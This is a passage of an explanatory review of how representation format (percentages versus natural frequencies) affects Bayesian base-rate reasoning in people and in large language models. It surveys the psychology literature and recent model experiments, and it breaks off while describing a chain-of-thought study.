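# Representation format and the probabilistic reasoning failures of large language models

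## Base-rate problems and the ways of writing them

In a base-rate problem, a person has to judge how probable a hypothesis is from a piece of evidence, the reliability of that evidence, and how common the hypothesized condition is. Psychologists have used these problems since the 1960s to test whether people reason by the rules of probability. Since the mid-1990s they have known that people answer correctly much more often when the numbers are given as counts of cases ("8 of 10 women") than as percentages. The human results cannot show whether wording also matters for large language models, but they provide test problems and an effect size for comparison.

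The best-known base-rate problem concerns breast-cancer screening. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) made the following version standard. Among forty-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has breast cancer and 9.6% for a woman who does not. The task is to find the probability that a woman from this group with a positive mammogram has breast cancer.

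The 1% is the base rate, or prior probability, which is how common the disease is before any evidence about this particular woman. The 80% is the hit rate, or sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that the test flags. The 9.6% is the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy women whom the test flags by mistake. The problem asks for the posterior probability, which is the probability of cancer given the positive result. It is about 7.8%, and few people guess that low. Eddy, who devised the original problem, reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%. An article from the Association for Psychological Science calls that survey informal and adds that physicians' estimates in later, systematic experiments ranged from 1% to 90%. Answers near the top of that range show base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate too little weight.

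### Three routes to 7.8%

The textbook route is Bayes' rule. Write H for the hypothesis (cancer) and D for the data (a positive mammogram). Then

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D given H) + P(not H) × P(D given not H)]

With the screening numbers, this is 0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096), or 0.008 ÷ 0.103, which gives 0.078. The 0.008 is the joint probability, the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. The 0.103 is the chance that she tests positive, whether or not she has cancer.

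The second route uses counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, and 8 ÷ 103 is again 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate figure. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 of the women have cancer.

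Bayes' rule also has an odds form, which Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, write as

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, measures how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. Here it is 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of roughly 1 to 12, which is the same 7.8%. This form separates the strength of the test from the rarity of the disease. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds by 8.3 whatever the base rate, but if the base rate were 10%, the same result would mean a 48% chance of cancer.

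The three inputs do not affect the answer equally. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a breathalyser that flags 90% of drunk drivers and 50% of sober ones, in a population where 10% are drunk. A positive result then means a 16.7% chance that the driver is drunk. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10% would raise that chance to 50%, while raising the hit rate to 100% would raise it only to about 18%. When the condition is rare, most positives come from the large group of non-cases, so a solver who overlooks the false-alarm rate can be as far off as one who overlooks the base rate.

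### Which counts count

A problem stated in percentages or single-case probabilities is in the probability format. Whether the problem gives one woman's probability or a percentage of women makes little difference, since the calculation is the same. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage checked this with 15 students, who together made 540 judgments in each wording. The students followed Bayes' rule in 66 of the judgments with single-case probabilities and in 60 of those with percentages of groups.

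Natural frequencies are counts from one imagined population that keep the base rate, such as 8 of 10 ill women and 95 of 990 healthy ones. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) warn in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that "1 of 10" alone is not a natural frequency, because it has meaning only in relation to the other counts and the total.

Normalised frequencies look like natural frequencies but lack their advantage. Suppose the problem reads: 1 of 100 women has cancer, 80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and 9.6 of 100 women without cancer test positive. Each statement refers to a different group of 100 women, a switch that *Simple tools for understanding risks* identifies as a source of confusion for doctors and patients. A solver who treats these numbers as natural frequencies and divides 80 by 80 + 9.6 gets 89%, which would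 be correct only if half of all women had breast cancer. Gigerenzer (2011) explains in *What are natural frequencies?* that normalising removes the base rate, so the solver has to multiply it back in. The arithmetic is therefore the same as in the percentage version.

Researchers have mistaken plain counts for natural frequencies. A 2011 trial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to present the benefits and harms of a drug. Gigerenzer replied that the trial had compared plain percentages with plain counts, such as 20 in every 1,000 people getting diarrhoea, which involve no Bayesian calculation to simplify. Experiments on language models that report a "frequency" condition need the same check, because they test natural frequencies only if the counts all come from one population.

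Counts also relate to what Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, calls ecological rationality, or how well a way of thinking fits the surroundings in which people use it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate this with an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her life, 10 of whom had a certain disease. A telltale symptom appeared in 8 of those 10 and in 95 of the others. She doesn't know percentages, but she needs only the 8 and the 95 to judge how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease. Ecological framing means putting a problem in a form or setting like those in which people meet uncertainty, such as counted objects or a familiar situation. A problem can have a familiar setting without counts, as the mammography problem does when it is written in percentages. It can also have counts with hardly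 any setting, as in a problem about marked balls in an urn.

### What the wrong answers give away

Wrong answers to these problems follow patterns. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage pooled 1,773 answers that 500 people gave to 19 problems and looked for the most common ones.

| Answer given | Value in the mammography problem | Share of answers, percentages | Share of answers, natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
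| Posterior probability (correct) | 7.8% | 16.9% | 38.5% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Joint probability | 0.8% | 12.1% | 6.2% |
| Base rate | 1% | 6.4% | 2.3% |

Someone who answers with the hit rate has confused how often cancer produces a positive test with how often a positive test means cancer. That answer ignores both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Someone who answers with the base rate has ignored the test result, which would be right only if the test had a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who answers with the joint probability has correctly multiplied the base rate by the hit rate but has not divided by the proportion of people who test positive. This solver has left out the false-alarm rate, so it would be a mistake to call the error base-rate neglect.

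Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also found a rarer error, which was to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. In the mammography problem this gives 70.4%, which is inside the range that Eddy's physicians favoured. An answer of "about 70%" therefore does not show by itself how a person reached it. An answer of 1% is also ambiguous, because it could be the base rate or the joint probability rounded up. Nearly half of the pooled answers matched none of the four values in the table.

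In the pooled data, writing the problem with counts instead of percentages more than doubles the share of correct answers and roughly halves the share of joint-probability answers. The share of people who answer with the hit rate stays at about one in nine. They can copy "8 of 10" from the problem as easily as "80%".

### How much counts help people

The founding experiment had 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote 15 problems in four versions, each using either percentages or counts and either a long or a short way of dividing up the information. The short versions gave the joint figure and the total directly. Each student solved every problem in two of the four versions, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was correct, allowing for rounding to a full percentage point, and the written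 working showed Bayes' rule or a valid shortcut. Slips in the final division did not disqualify an answer.

| Version | Mammography wording, abridged | Sum left to do | Bayesian answers, all 15 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, long | 1% ill; 80% of the ill positive; 9.6% of the healthy positive | 0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 16% |
| Percentages, short | 10.3% positive; 0.8% ill and positive | 0.8 ÷ 10.3 | 28% |
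| Counts, long | 10 of 1,000 ill; 8 of 10 positive; 95 of 990 positive | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) | 46% |
| Counts, short | 103 of 1,000 positive; 8 of 1,000 ill and positive | 8 ÷ 103 | 50% |

The long percentage version did worst in all 15 problems. The two short versions require the same single division, but the one with counts did much better than the one with percentages (50% against 28%). Any explanation of the effect has to account for this gap. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage's pooled figures include the answers to the two long versions, so they are not independent confirmation.

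The Salzburg students' result of about half correct with natural frequencies was unusually high. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, covering two decades of such studies, found on average 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). An earlier conference summary, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covers 90 measured effects from 30 papers and notes that the advantage of natural frequencies shrank when both versions came with a picture or used the short wording. It is not obvious why the Salzburg students did twice as well as the average. The experimenters paid them and set no tight time limit, and the two sessions took about two hours in all, which may partly explain the difference.

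Experts also get these problems wrong. The most quoted figure about them comes from a training session at which Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists a version of the mammography problem (hit rate 90%, false-alarm rate 9%). At the start, only 21% answered correctly, while 60% answered 80% to 90% and 19% answered 1%. Gigerenzer then taught them to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, and by the end of the session 87% could solve the problem. The rise from 21% to 87% therefore reflects both the training and the change of format, although Hoffrage and colleagues cite it as a plain comparison of formats. A much smaller study of doctors isolates the effect of format better. Of 24 experienced physicians who received the figures for a colon-cancer test as probabilities, 1 found the right answer or came close, compared with 16 of another 24 who received the same figures as natural frequencies,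 without any training.

People do not always calculate in the format in which a problem is written. Weber and colleagues gave 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in counts and one in probabilities, and asked them to write down their working. When the problem was in counts, 49% of the students converted them to probabilities. Only 9% of those who converted reached a correct solution, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. When the problem was in probabilities, 18% rewrote them as counts, and 53% of these students succeeded, compared with 13% of those who kept the probabilities. The students chose their own method, so some of the difference could reflect differences between the students who chose each one. However, the mathematically strongest group in the sample was no more inclined to use counts than the rest.

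Skill with numbers also matters, and counts help most those who already have it. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 346 college students an 11-question numeracy test and two base-rate problems, one about Down's syndrome screening and one about drunk driving. Among the more numerate half, counts raised the share of correct answers from 1% to 27% on the medical problem and from 7% to 31% on the driving problem. Among the less numerate half, the share rose from 0% to 7% and from 1% to 10%. Many of the errors with counts had the right numerator but the wrong total, such as 55 of 10,000 (again the joint probability) instead of 55 of 555.

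### How a language model arrives at a number

Gigerenzer remarked in 2011 that it makes no difference to a computer program whether its input is conditional probabilities or natural frequencies. That is true of a program that applies Bayes' rule, but a language model works differently. It produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step a neural network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces a number such as "7.8%" in the same way, as a handful of tokens. In a direct answer, the model gives a number without writing any steps first, so the whole calculation has to take place inside the network before the first digit appears. In a chain of thought, the model writes steps before its answer, because the prompt asks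 for them or because its developers trained it to. Later steps can then use intermediate results, such as 0.008, that are already in the text. Some models also have a code tool, which runs a short program the model writes and adds the result to the text. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model still has to put the right numbers into the right formula. Many current models write a long chain of thought by default, often hidden from the user, so an answer that shows only a number is not necessarily direct. Writing steps also allows a model to turn percentages into counts before calculating, or counts back into percentages, as Weber's students could.

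## Four explanations of why format might matter

Psychologists broadly agree that natural frequencies help people, but they disagree about why. The answer determines what to expect of a language model. If counts help because of how humans evolved, a model need not show the effect. If they help because they shorten the arithmetic, any system with limited computation should show it. Two more explanations come mainly from research on the models themselves. In both, the format of the numbers matters less than whether the problem looks familiar or prompts a calculation.

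### Minds tuned to counted cases

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare formats to systems of numerals. A researcher who tests whether a system can multiply by feeding it Roman numerals may get mostly garbage, even if the system multiplies perfectly well in Arabic numerals. They think psychologists made this mistake when they tested people's grasp of Bayes' rule with percentages, which came into common use only in the 19th century. They argue that any ability to reason about uncertainty that evolved before then must work on an older kind of information, and they propose a running count of cases. They call gathering such counts natural sampling. The learner meets cases one at a time, and nobody decides beforehand how many of each kind there will be. (A researcher who recruits 100 patients and 100 healthy controls fixes these numbers, so the base rate disappears from the data.) Bumblebees, ducks,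 rats and ants forage as if they tracked frequencies by natural sampling. A learner with such counts can ignore the base rate without making an error, because the counts already reflect it.

Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, defend a bolder version, the "frequentist hypothesis", which holds that some of the mind's reasoning mechanisms take frequencies as input and produce frequencies as output. A hunter can remember how many past trips to the north canyon succeeded, but no sense organ could detect that today's trip has a 0.25 probability of success, because the trip will either succeed or fail. They conclude that no organism can evolve a mechanism for a format that did not regularly exist. They also reject the usual explanation of people's errors, that Bayes' rule is too hard for a limited mind, because a pocket calculator can apply the rule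 with a line or two of code and human vision needs far more complex machinery. Their experiments used a problem that most of the medical staff who tried it at Harvard in 1978 got wrong. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the task is to find the chance that someone who tests positive is ill (about 2%, if the test catches every case). When they rewrote the problem in counts, 76% of people solved it.

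The two papers make different claims, although critics often treat them together. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage never argued that people cannot reason about single cases. In a 2007 commentary they went further and wrote that nobody could derive their predictions from the evolutionary argument, and that they had derived them only from the calculations each format requires. That leaves few results that evolution alone would explain. The evidence on learning from experience is also mixed. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, cite a series of studies in which people updated probabilities well after meeting cases one by one. But in a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, with feedback after each, and then estimated how often each symptom occurred with a rare disease and with a common one. Their estimates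 reflected how strongly a symptom seemed to indicate a disease, not how common the disease was, even though they had just sampled the cases naturally.

A language model might inherit a preference for counts, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage extended natural sampling "from animal foraging to neural networks". Two of the 2007 commentators, Lagnado and Shanks, described how a simple network could learn to solve the diagnosis problem by training on many cases with varying base rates and test results. It would learn that the right diagnosis depends on both. A language model's training is similar in one respect, because the model adjusts to how often words follow other words over a very long series of examples. However, the cases it samples are pieces of text. Developers filter and reweight this text, and writers mention rare events more often than the events happen. A prompt that includes "8 of 10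 women" also describes a count rather than presenting the cases themselves, as a textbook problem does for a student.

Cosmides and Tooby's principle that a mechanism suits the formats that regularly reached it gives a reason to doubt that language models inherit the human preference for counts. The relevant formats for a model are those in its training text, which is full of percentages and of worked solutions by Bayes' rule. The preference could still pass to models by a weaker route. People make fewer mistakes with counts, so the solutions in counts that a model learns from may be correct more often. If models inherit the human effect in full, counts should help in every condition, including when the model has plenty of room to calculate. A more careful reading of the principle predicts only that models do best in whichever format had the most good examples in training.

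### Fewer steps and visible subsets

The main rival explanation requires no evolutionary history. Counts save the solver of the mammography problem a subtraction and two multiplications, but Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, place more weight on whether the solver can see how the groups are related. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 who test positive, who are among the 1,000. According to the nested-sets hypothesis, people handle simple relations among sets well, so they succeed when the wording shows which group lies inside which. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, think counts make the problem both easier to picture and easier to calculate.

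If this is right, anything that shows the subsets should help, even without counts of people. Girotto and Gonzalez tested this in 2001 with 80 French students, in an experiment that Barbey and Sloman rely on heavily. The problem concerned one person, who had "4 chances out of 100" of an infection. Of those 4 chances, 3 went with a positive test, as did 12 of the other 96. Only 8% of students answered correctly when asked for the probability of infection after a positive test. When asked first for the chances of a positive test and then for how many of those went with infection, 43% did. When the problem used counts of people, the same change in the question raised success from 18% to 58%. In another of their experiments, success fell from 53% to 35% when the problem gave the number of healthy people who tested negative instead of positive, which added a subtraction. Nobody succeeded when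 the counts came from separate samples.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied, in the same commentary, that the nested-sets hypothesis merely restates two equations from their 1995 paper. The "chances" are the same whole numbers as natural frequencies and lead to the same calculation, so on their analysis both should help equally. Their claim to have made the point first is fair, which means that much of the dispute is about credit and that the computational half of the 1995 paper belongs with this second view. Some disagreement of substance remains. Johnson and Tubau cite later studies in which "chances" helped less than counts of people, and in which people who read the chances as frequencies did better than those who read them as single-case probabilities. These findings slightly favour the first view.

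In the two short versions of the Salzburg experiment, the form of the answer differed along with the form of the data. Both versions left a single division, but students given percentages had to write one percentage, while those given counts filled in "__ out of __" and could write 8 out of 103 without dividing. The gap in their results (28% correct with percentages, 50% with counts) may therefore be compatible with an explanation based on the number of steps. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, varied the form of the data and the form of the answer separately. Counts led to better performance only when the solution took one step and the question also asked for counts. When the question concerned a sample of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if it asked for a probability, which needs no rescaling.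 If an experiment on language models changes the data and the answer format together, it will be similarly unclear which change affected performance.

Wording can hide subsets even when the numbers are natural frequencies. Sirota and colleagues ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using screening problems such as a test for Down's syndrome in pregnancy. The standard text said that "12 of every 15 such women" would test positive. The improved text named the group each time and introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add. Natural frequencies beat single-case probabilities only with the improved wording. Evans, Handley and colleagues (2000), in *Frequency versus probability formats in statistical word problems*, had already found that counts helped only when they made it easier to picture one set inside another. But they also found that people were more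 likely to answer with the base rate and ignore the test result when the question asked for a frequency.

Barbey and Sloman also claim that people have two systems of reasoning, one associative and one rule-based, and that making subsets visible engages the rule-based system. In their reply to the commentators, they report general agreement that making the sets visible reduces base-rate neglect, but much less agreement that this implies two systems. Keren, van Rooij and Schul objected in their commentary that almost any architecture of mind could produce the effect. This objection weakens the two-systems claim but makes the rest of the view easier to apply to machines, because if almost any reasoner benefits from a problem laid out in fewer steps, a neural network should too.

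For language models the prediction depends on how much computation the model has before it commits to a number. Counts should help in a direct answer. With a chain of thought the advantage should shrink, and with a code tool it should disappear. A larger or better-trained network might also manage the whole calculation internally and show no advantage even in direct answers. The view makes a few sharper predictions as well:

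- Short percentages, with the joint figure and the total already worked out, should help a direct answer almost as much as counts do.
- "Chances" with the same nested structure should help as much as counts of people.
- Normalised frequencies, such as 80 of 100 and 9.6 of 100, should not help at all.

Someone who thinks that frequencies are special in themselves would expect a different result on at least the first two.

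### Recognising a known problem

A third possibility is that a model solves the mammography problem because the problem was in its training data. The standard numbers have been in print since 1995, and many textbooks and web pages repeat them. The model could have memorised the answer, 7.8%, or a method that it applies whenever a question looks like a Bayes exercise. Changing the numbers would expose only a memorised answer, because a memorised method would still work as long as the model recognised the type of problem.

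Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, offer a way to test for this. They say that a model has token bias if changing a question's wording, but not its logic, shifts the answers in a predictable direction. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4 answered a new question of the same kind correctly when given the Linda problem as a worked example, but got it wrong when the researchers renamed Linda "Bob" in the example. They also took a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses and replaced the horses with other animals, such as bunnies, in some versions changing the numbers too. GPT-4 and Claude both did significantly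 worse.

Jiang and colleagues use a statistical test to compare each model's answers to the original questions and their altered versions. A model that reasons will still make occasional mistakes, but it should fail on only the original about as often as on only the altered version. If it solves, say, 30 pairs only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form, the test statistic is (10 − 30) ÷ √(10 + 30), or about −3.2, which would rarely occur by chance. They conclude that most of the models they tested solved classic problems largely by relying on surface patterns.

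The evidence is a limited guide to base-rate problems. The paper appeared in June 2024, before developers trained models to write long chains of thought by default, and its problems involved conjunctions, syllogisms and one puzzle. A drop in accuracy also shows only that wording matters, which is true of people too. In one study that Johnson and Tubau describe, members of the public solved a problem about liars with red noses twice as often as one about cancer tests (26% against 13%), but this does not suggest that they had memorised the red-nose problem. Evidence for recognition would be accuracy that is highest on the famous wording and falls as the wording moves away from it, even if the new version is clearer.

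If models solve these problems by recognising them, the format of the numbers has no special effect. The percentage and natural-frequency versions of the mammography problem are both famous, so a model could recognise either. It might even do better on the percentage version, because that is the usual form of a Bayes exercise. Disguising the problem should hurt performance more than changing its format. Written steps or a code tool would help only if the model first identified the type of problem.

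### Resemblance in place of calculation

The last explanation starts from the study of human judgment. In the 1970s Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and told them that each described someone picked at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. People judged the chance that a sketch described an engineer mostly by how much it sounded like an engineer. Whether the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse made much less difference than it should have. Kahneman and Tversky called this judging by representativeness, and it became the leading account of base-rate neglect.

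Resemblance has weaknesses as an explanation of errors on the numerical textbook problems. Of the medical staff who tried the Harvard problem, 45% answered 95%. Lagnado and Shanks point out in their commentary that people who give this answer have probably made a calculation, though a wrong one, by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 100%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that 65% of wrong answers from children, laypeople and experts followed one of six simple rules. Resemblance is more plausible when the evidence is a description without a hit rate or false-alarm rate, because the solver then has no numbers to put into a wrong rule.

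Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to models, proposing that a model has one mode of judgment that follows Bayes' rule and another that rates how closely the evidence resembles a typical member of the class. In their experiments, the leading models of 2024 mostly calculated when a problem supplied every number and judged by resemblance when the evidence was a telling description. On this account, the errors occur because the model doesn't start the calculation, so a model that can state and apply Bayes' rule could still neglect the base rate.

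They also offer a conjecture about where the two modes come from. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r, by reducing the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

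where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher it falls to 0.13. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Li and Rui observe that the formula compares one answer of each kind and has no term for how common either kind is. They argue that this teaches the network to seize on whatever features distinguish the preferred answer, and that the language model ends up oversensitive to telling features in general. The habit of calculating would come from a different part of the training data, the many mathematics problems with worked solutions, from which the model memorises the steps. A question that looks like those problems would set off the steps, and any other question would leave the model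 to judge by resemblance.

Li and Rui did not test any of this, and the argument has a gap. The formula lacks a base rate for preferred and rejected answers, which is not the same as the base rate of a disease or a profession in the question. If annotators preferred answers that took the disease's rarity into account, the same formula would train the model to do so. Base-rate neglect could also come from the model's original training text, an obvious alternative source because people wrote it and people judge by resemblance. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help separate the two explanations. If the neglect were just as strong before, that would count against the conjecture.

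### What each view predicts

The four views can all be true together. Li and Rui's account already combines the last two, since their models calculate when they recognise a textbook problem and otherwise rely on resemblance. It is still useful to ask which view explains a given error. The first two both predict that counts will improve direct answers, so distinguishing them requires testing whether the improvement remains when the model can write out its steps. A comparison is uninformative if the model answers every version correctly, because counts cannot improve its score.

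| View | Counts replace percentages | Disguised wording, same logic | Reasoning or code allowed | Numbers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to experience | Clear gain, if models inherit the human preference | Little change while the counts remain | Counts keep some advantage | Fair estimates where the training text reflects real frequencies |
| Fewer steps and visible subsets | Gain in direct answers, and a similar gain from other wordings that show the subsets | Harm only if the new wording hides which group a number describes | Accuracy rises and the gap between formats closes | Counts save no steps; any calculation is only as good as the numbers the model supplies |
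| Recognition of known problems | Little change if both versions are familiar | Large drop in accuracy | Helps only if the model identifies the type of problem | Large drop, because the question no longer looks like the exercise |
| Resemblance in place of base rates | Little change when the numbers already prompt a calculation | Harm if the wording stops prompting a calculation or adds a telling description | Large gain if the steps apply Bayes' rule, none if they only discuss resemblance | Strong base-rate neglect, with answers that follow resemblance |

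## Do counts in place of percentages change a model's answer?

Current language models solve a standard base-rate problem about equally well in percentages and in counts, as long as they have room to write out their steps. The most direct comparison is one of five experiments on biases in models' judgments in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). All six model configurations scored so close to perfect with percentages that there was almost no room for counts to improve their answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether counts help on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong.

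### Twenty scenarios in both formats

Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios that avoid the wording of the classic problems, and used 4 in a trial run and the other 20 in the main experiment. Each scenario had two versions of the test, one with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the other with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The base rate was 1%, 10% or 30%, and every problem was written both in percentages and in counts out of 10,000 people, for a total of 240 problems. In the text, Jhang explained what a positive result meant and stated that the person was picked at random from those who had tested positive, with nothing else known.

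The calculations for the three base rates, using the first test, are below. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 1 to 99 become −4.60.

| Base rate | Positive cases | Positive non-cases | Correct answer | Log-odds of base rate | Log-odds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 90 ÷ 1,080 = 8.33% | −4.60 | −2.40 |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 900 ÷ 1,800 = 50% | −2.20 | 0 |
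| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 700 of 7,000 | 2,700 ÷ 3,400 = 79.41% | −0.85 | 1.35 |

On this scale, Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the base rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 and its logarithm is 2.20, so each correct answer lies 2.20 above its base rate. Jhang fitted a straight line through a model's three answers, with the log-odds of the base rate on the horizontal axis, and used its slope to measure how strongly the answers follow the base rate. Correct answers give a slope of 1. A model that repeated the hit rate every time would get a slope of 0. A model that gave the base rate half its proper weight would get a slope of 0.5, with answers of about 47%, 75% and 85%.

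The slope misses some errors. A model that ignored the test and repeated the base rate would also get a slope of 1. One that answered with the joint probability (0.9%, 9% and 27%) would get 0.99, although all three answers are far too low. Jhang therefore also measured how many percentage points the answers were from the correct ones on average.

The models answered in late October and early November 2026. Five of the six configurations ran at a low, medium or high reasoning setting. The sixth was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with its thinking mode switched off. Jhang calls the answers below "direct", meaning only that the model gave one number instead of several. The prompt allowed text before the number on the last line, so even Qwen3-8B could work the problem out in writing first.

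| Configuration | Slope, percentages | Slope, counts | Average error with percentages, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 1.0000 | 1.0001 | 0.0017 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.0024 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.0018 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.0018 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 1.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1.0017 | 1.0004 | 0.0220 |

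These errors are mostly rounding. Solving every problem correctly and rounding each answer to two decimal places (8.33% for 8.3333…%) would give an average error of 0.0018 points, exactly the figure for both Gemini configurations. Even Qwen3-8B was off by only about 0.02 points. Its slope was closer to 1 with counts, but the difference of 0.0013 is too small to matter in practice. The answers were also stable. When Jhang gave each configuration 48 of the problems a second time, the Gemini configurations repeated all 48 answers exactly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the least consistent, repeated 41.

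People solve only about 4% of such problems when they are stated in percentages. The models did not have that difficulty. They could not have memorised the answers, because the scenarios were new, but they may have recognised the type of exercise.

Some models fell slightly short of perfect scores in one other condition, where Jhang asked for five weighted estimates of each probability and took their weighted average. Claude Sonnet 5.5's slope fell to 0.939 with percentages and 0.943 with counts, and its average error with percentages rose to about one point. Qwen3-8B's slopes were 0.989 and 0.988. Counts hardly helped, but the errors were so small that there was very little room for improvement. The errors also came from the request for five estimates, and counts would not obviously make that request easier.

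### Why perfect scores leave the question open

Jhang had intended to test the effect of format formally. In a plan published before the main experiment, Jhang predicted a higher slope with counts than with percentages and set 0.20 as the smallest difference that would matter. That difference is not trivial, because at a base rate of 1%, a model with a slope of 0.80 that gave the test result its full weight would answer 18.6% instead of 8.3%. The plan also included a check for problems that were too easy. The trial run triggered this check because all six configurations answered all 48 single-number problems to within one percentage point, so Jhang dropped the formal tests and reported the slopes as description only.

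Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. Suppose that counts halve a model's chance of error. If the model gets 40% of the percentage versions wrong, counts reduce its error rate by 20 points. But if it gets none wrong, there are no errors to reduce, and the experiment gives the same result as it would if counts were useless. The benefit can also be hidden when problems are too hard. Chapman and Liu's less numerate students rarely solved the problems in either format and gained little from counts. A fair test of format needs problems that the solver gets right some but not all of the time.

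All six configurations weighted the base rate correctly when the problems used percentages. If a current model with room to write out its steps neglects a base rate in ordinary use, the percentage format alone is therefore an unlikely cause. The perfect scores do not show which explanation of the human effect is right. They fit the view that counts help by saving steps, since the models could write their steps down. But a model that had inherited the human preference for counted cases would also score 100% in both formats if the problems were easy enough.

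Two features of the design would also have made a positive result harder to interpret. As Jhang points out, the counts required less calculation, so a gain could have come from either the format or the shorter calculation. Separating the two would require a third version, like Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's short percentages. The models also had to answer with a percentage even when the problem used counts. This kept the form of the answer constant, but it may have reduced any benefit from counts, since Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that counts helped people only when the question asked for counts too.

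An effect is most likely to appear when a model has to give its number immediately. Small models make large errors under those conditions. On Jhang's later problems, which embedded the numbers in prose, Qwen3-8B's single estimates were off by 37 points on average. A further series gave four models prose problems in both formats with thinking switched off, but its planned comparisons were between answer scales (0 to 100 against 0 to 13 or 15), not between percentages and counts. Still, on the 0-to-100 scale, Jhang's check for copied figures found a match in 31% of responses when the problem used percentages and in 5% when it used counts. Counts may discourage a model from repeating the hit rate, but the difference could also arise merely because a figure such as 2,700 does not fit on a scale that stops at 100.

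### Telling a model to count

Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, used a single puzzle for schoolchildren to examine whether models convert percentages into counts on their own. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and book 3 lies next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere. The cat says the card is not next to it. The task is to determine whether book 3 is the right choice.

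In counts, the card is next to the cat in 90 of 100 cases, and the cat denies this in 18 of them. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says 9 times that the card is elsewhere. The cat therefore says that the card is elsewhere in 27 cases, and the card is next to it in 18 of those, so book 3 is the better choice, with a probability of 67%. Odds give the same result, since prior odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.90 come to 2 to 1.

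In February 2025, Araya tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Araya told the models to solve the problem step by step, and all three wrote out their reasoning. Every version of the prompt gave the numbers as percentages, and Araya changed only the instruction at the end, adding a new element to it each time.

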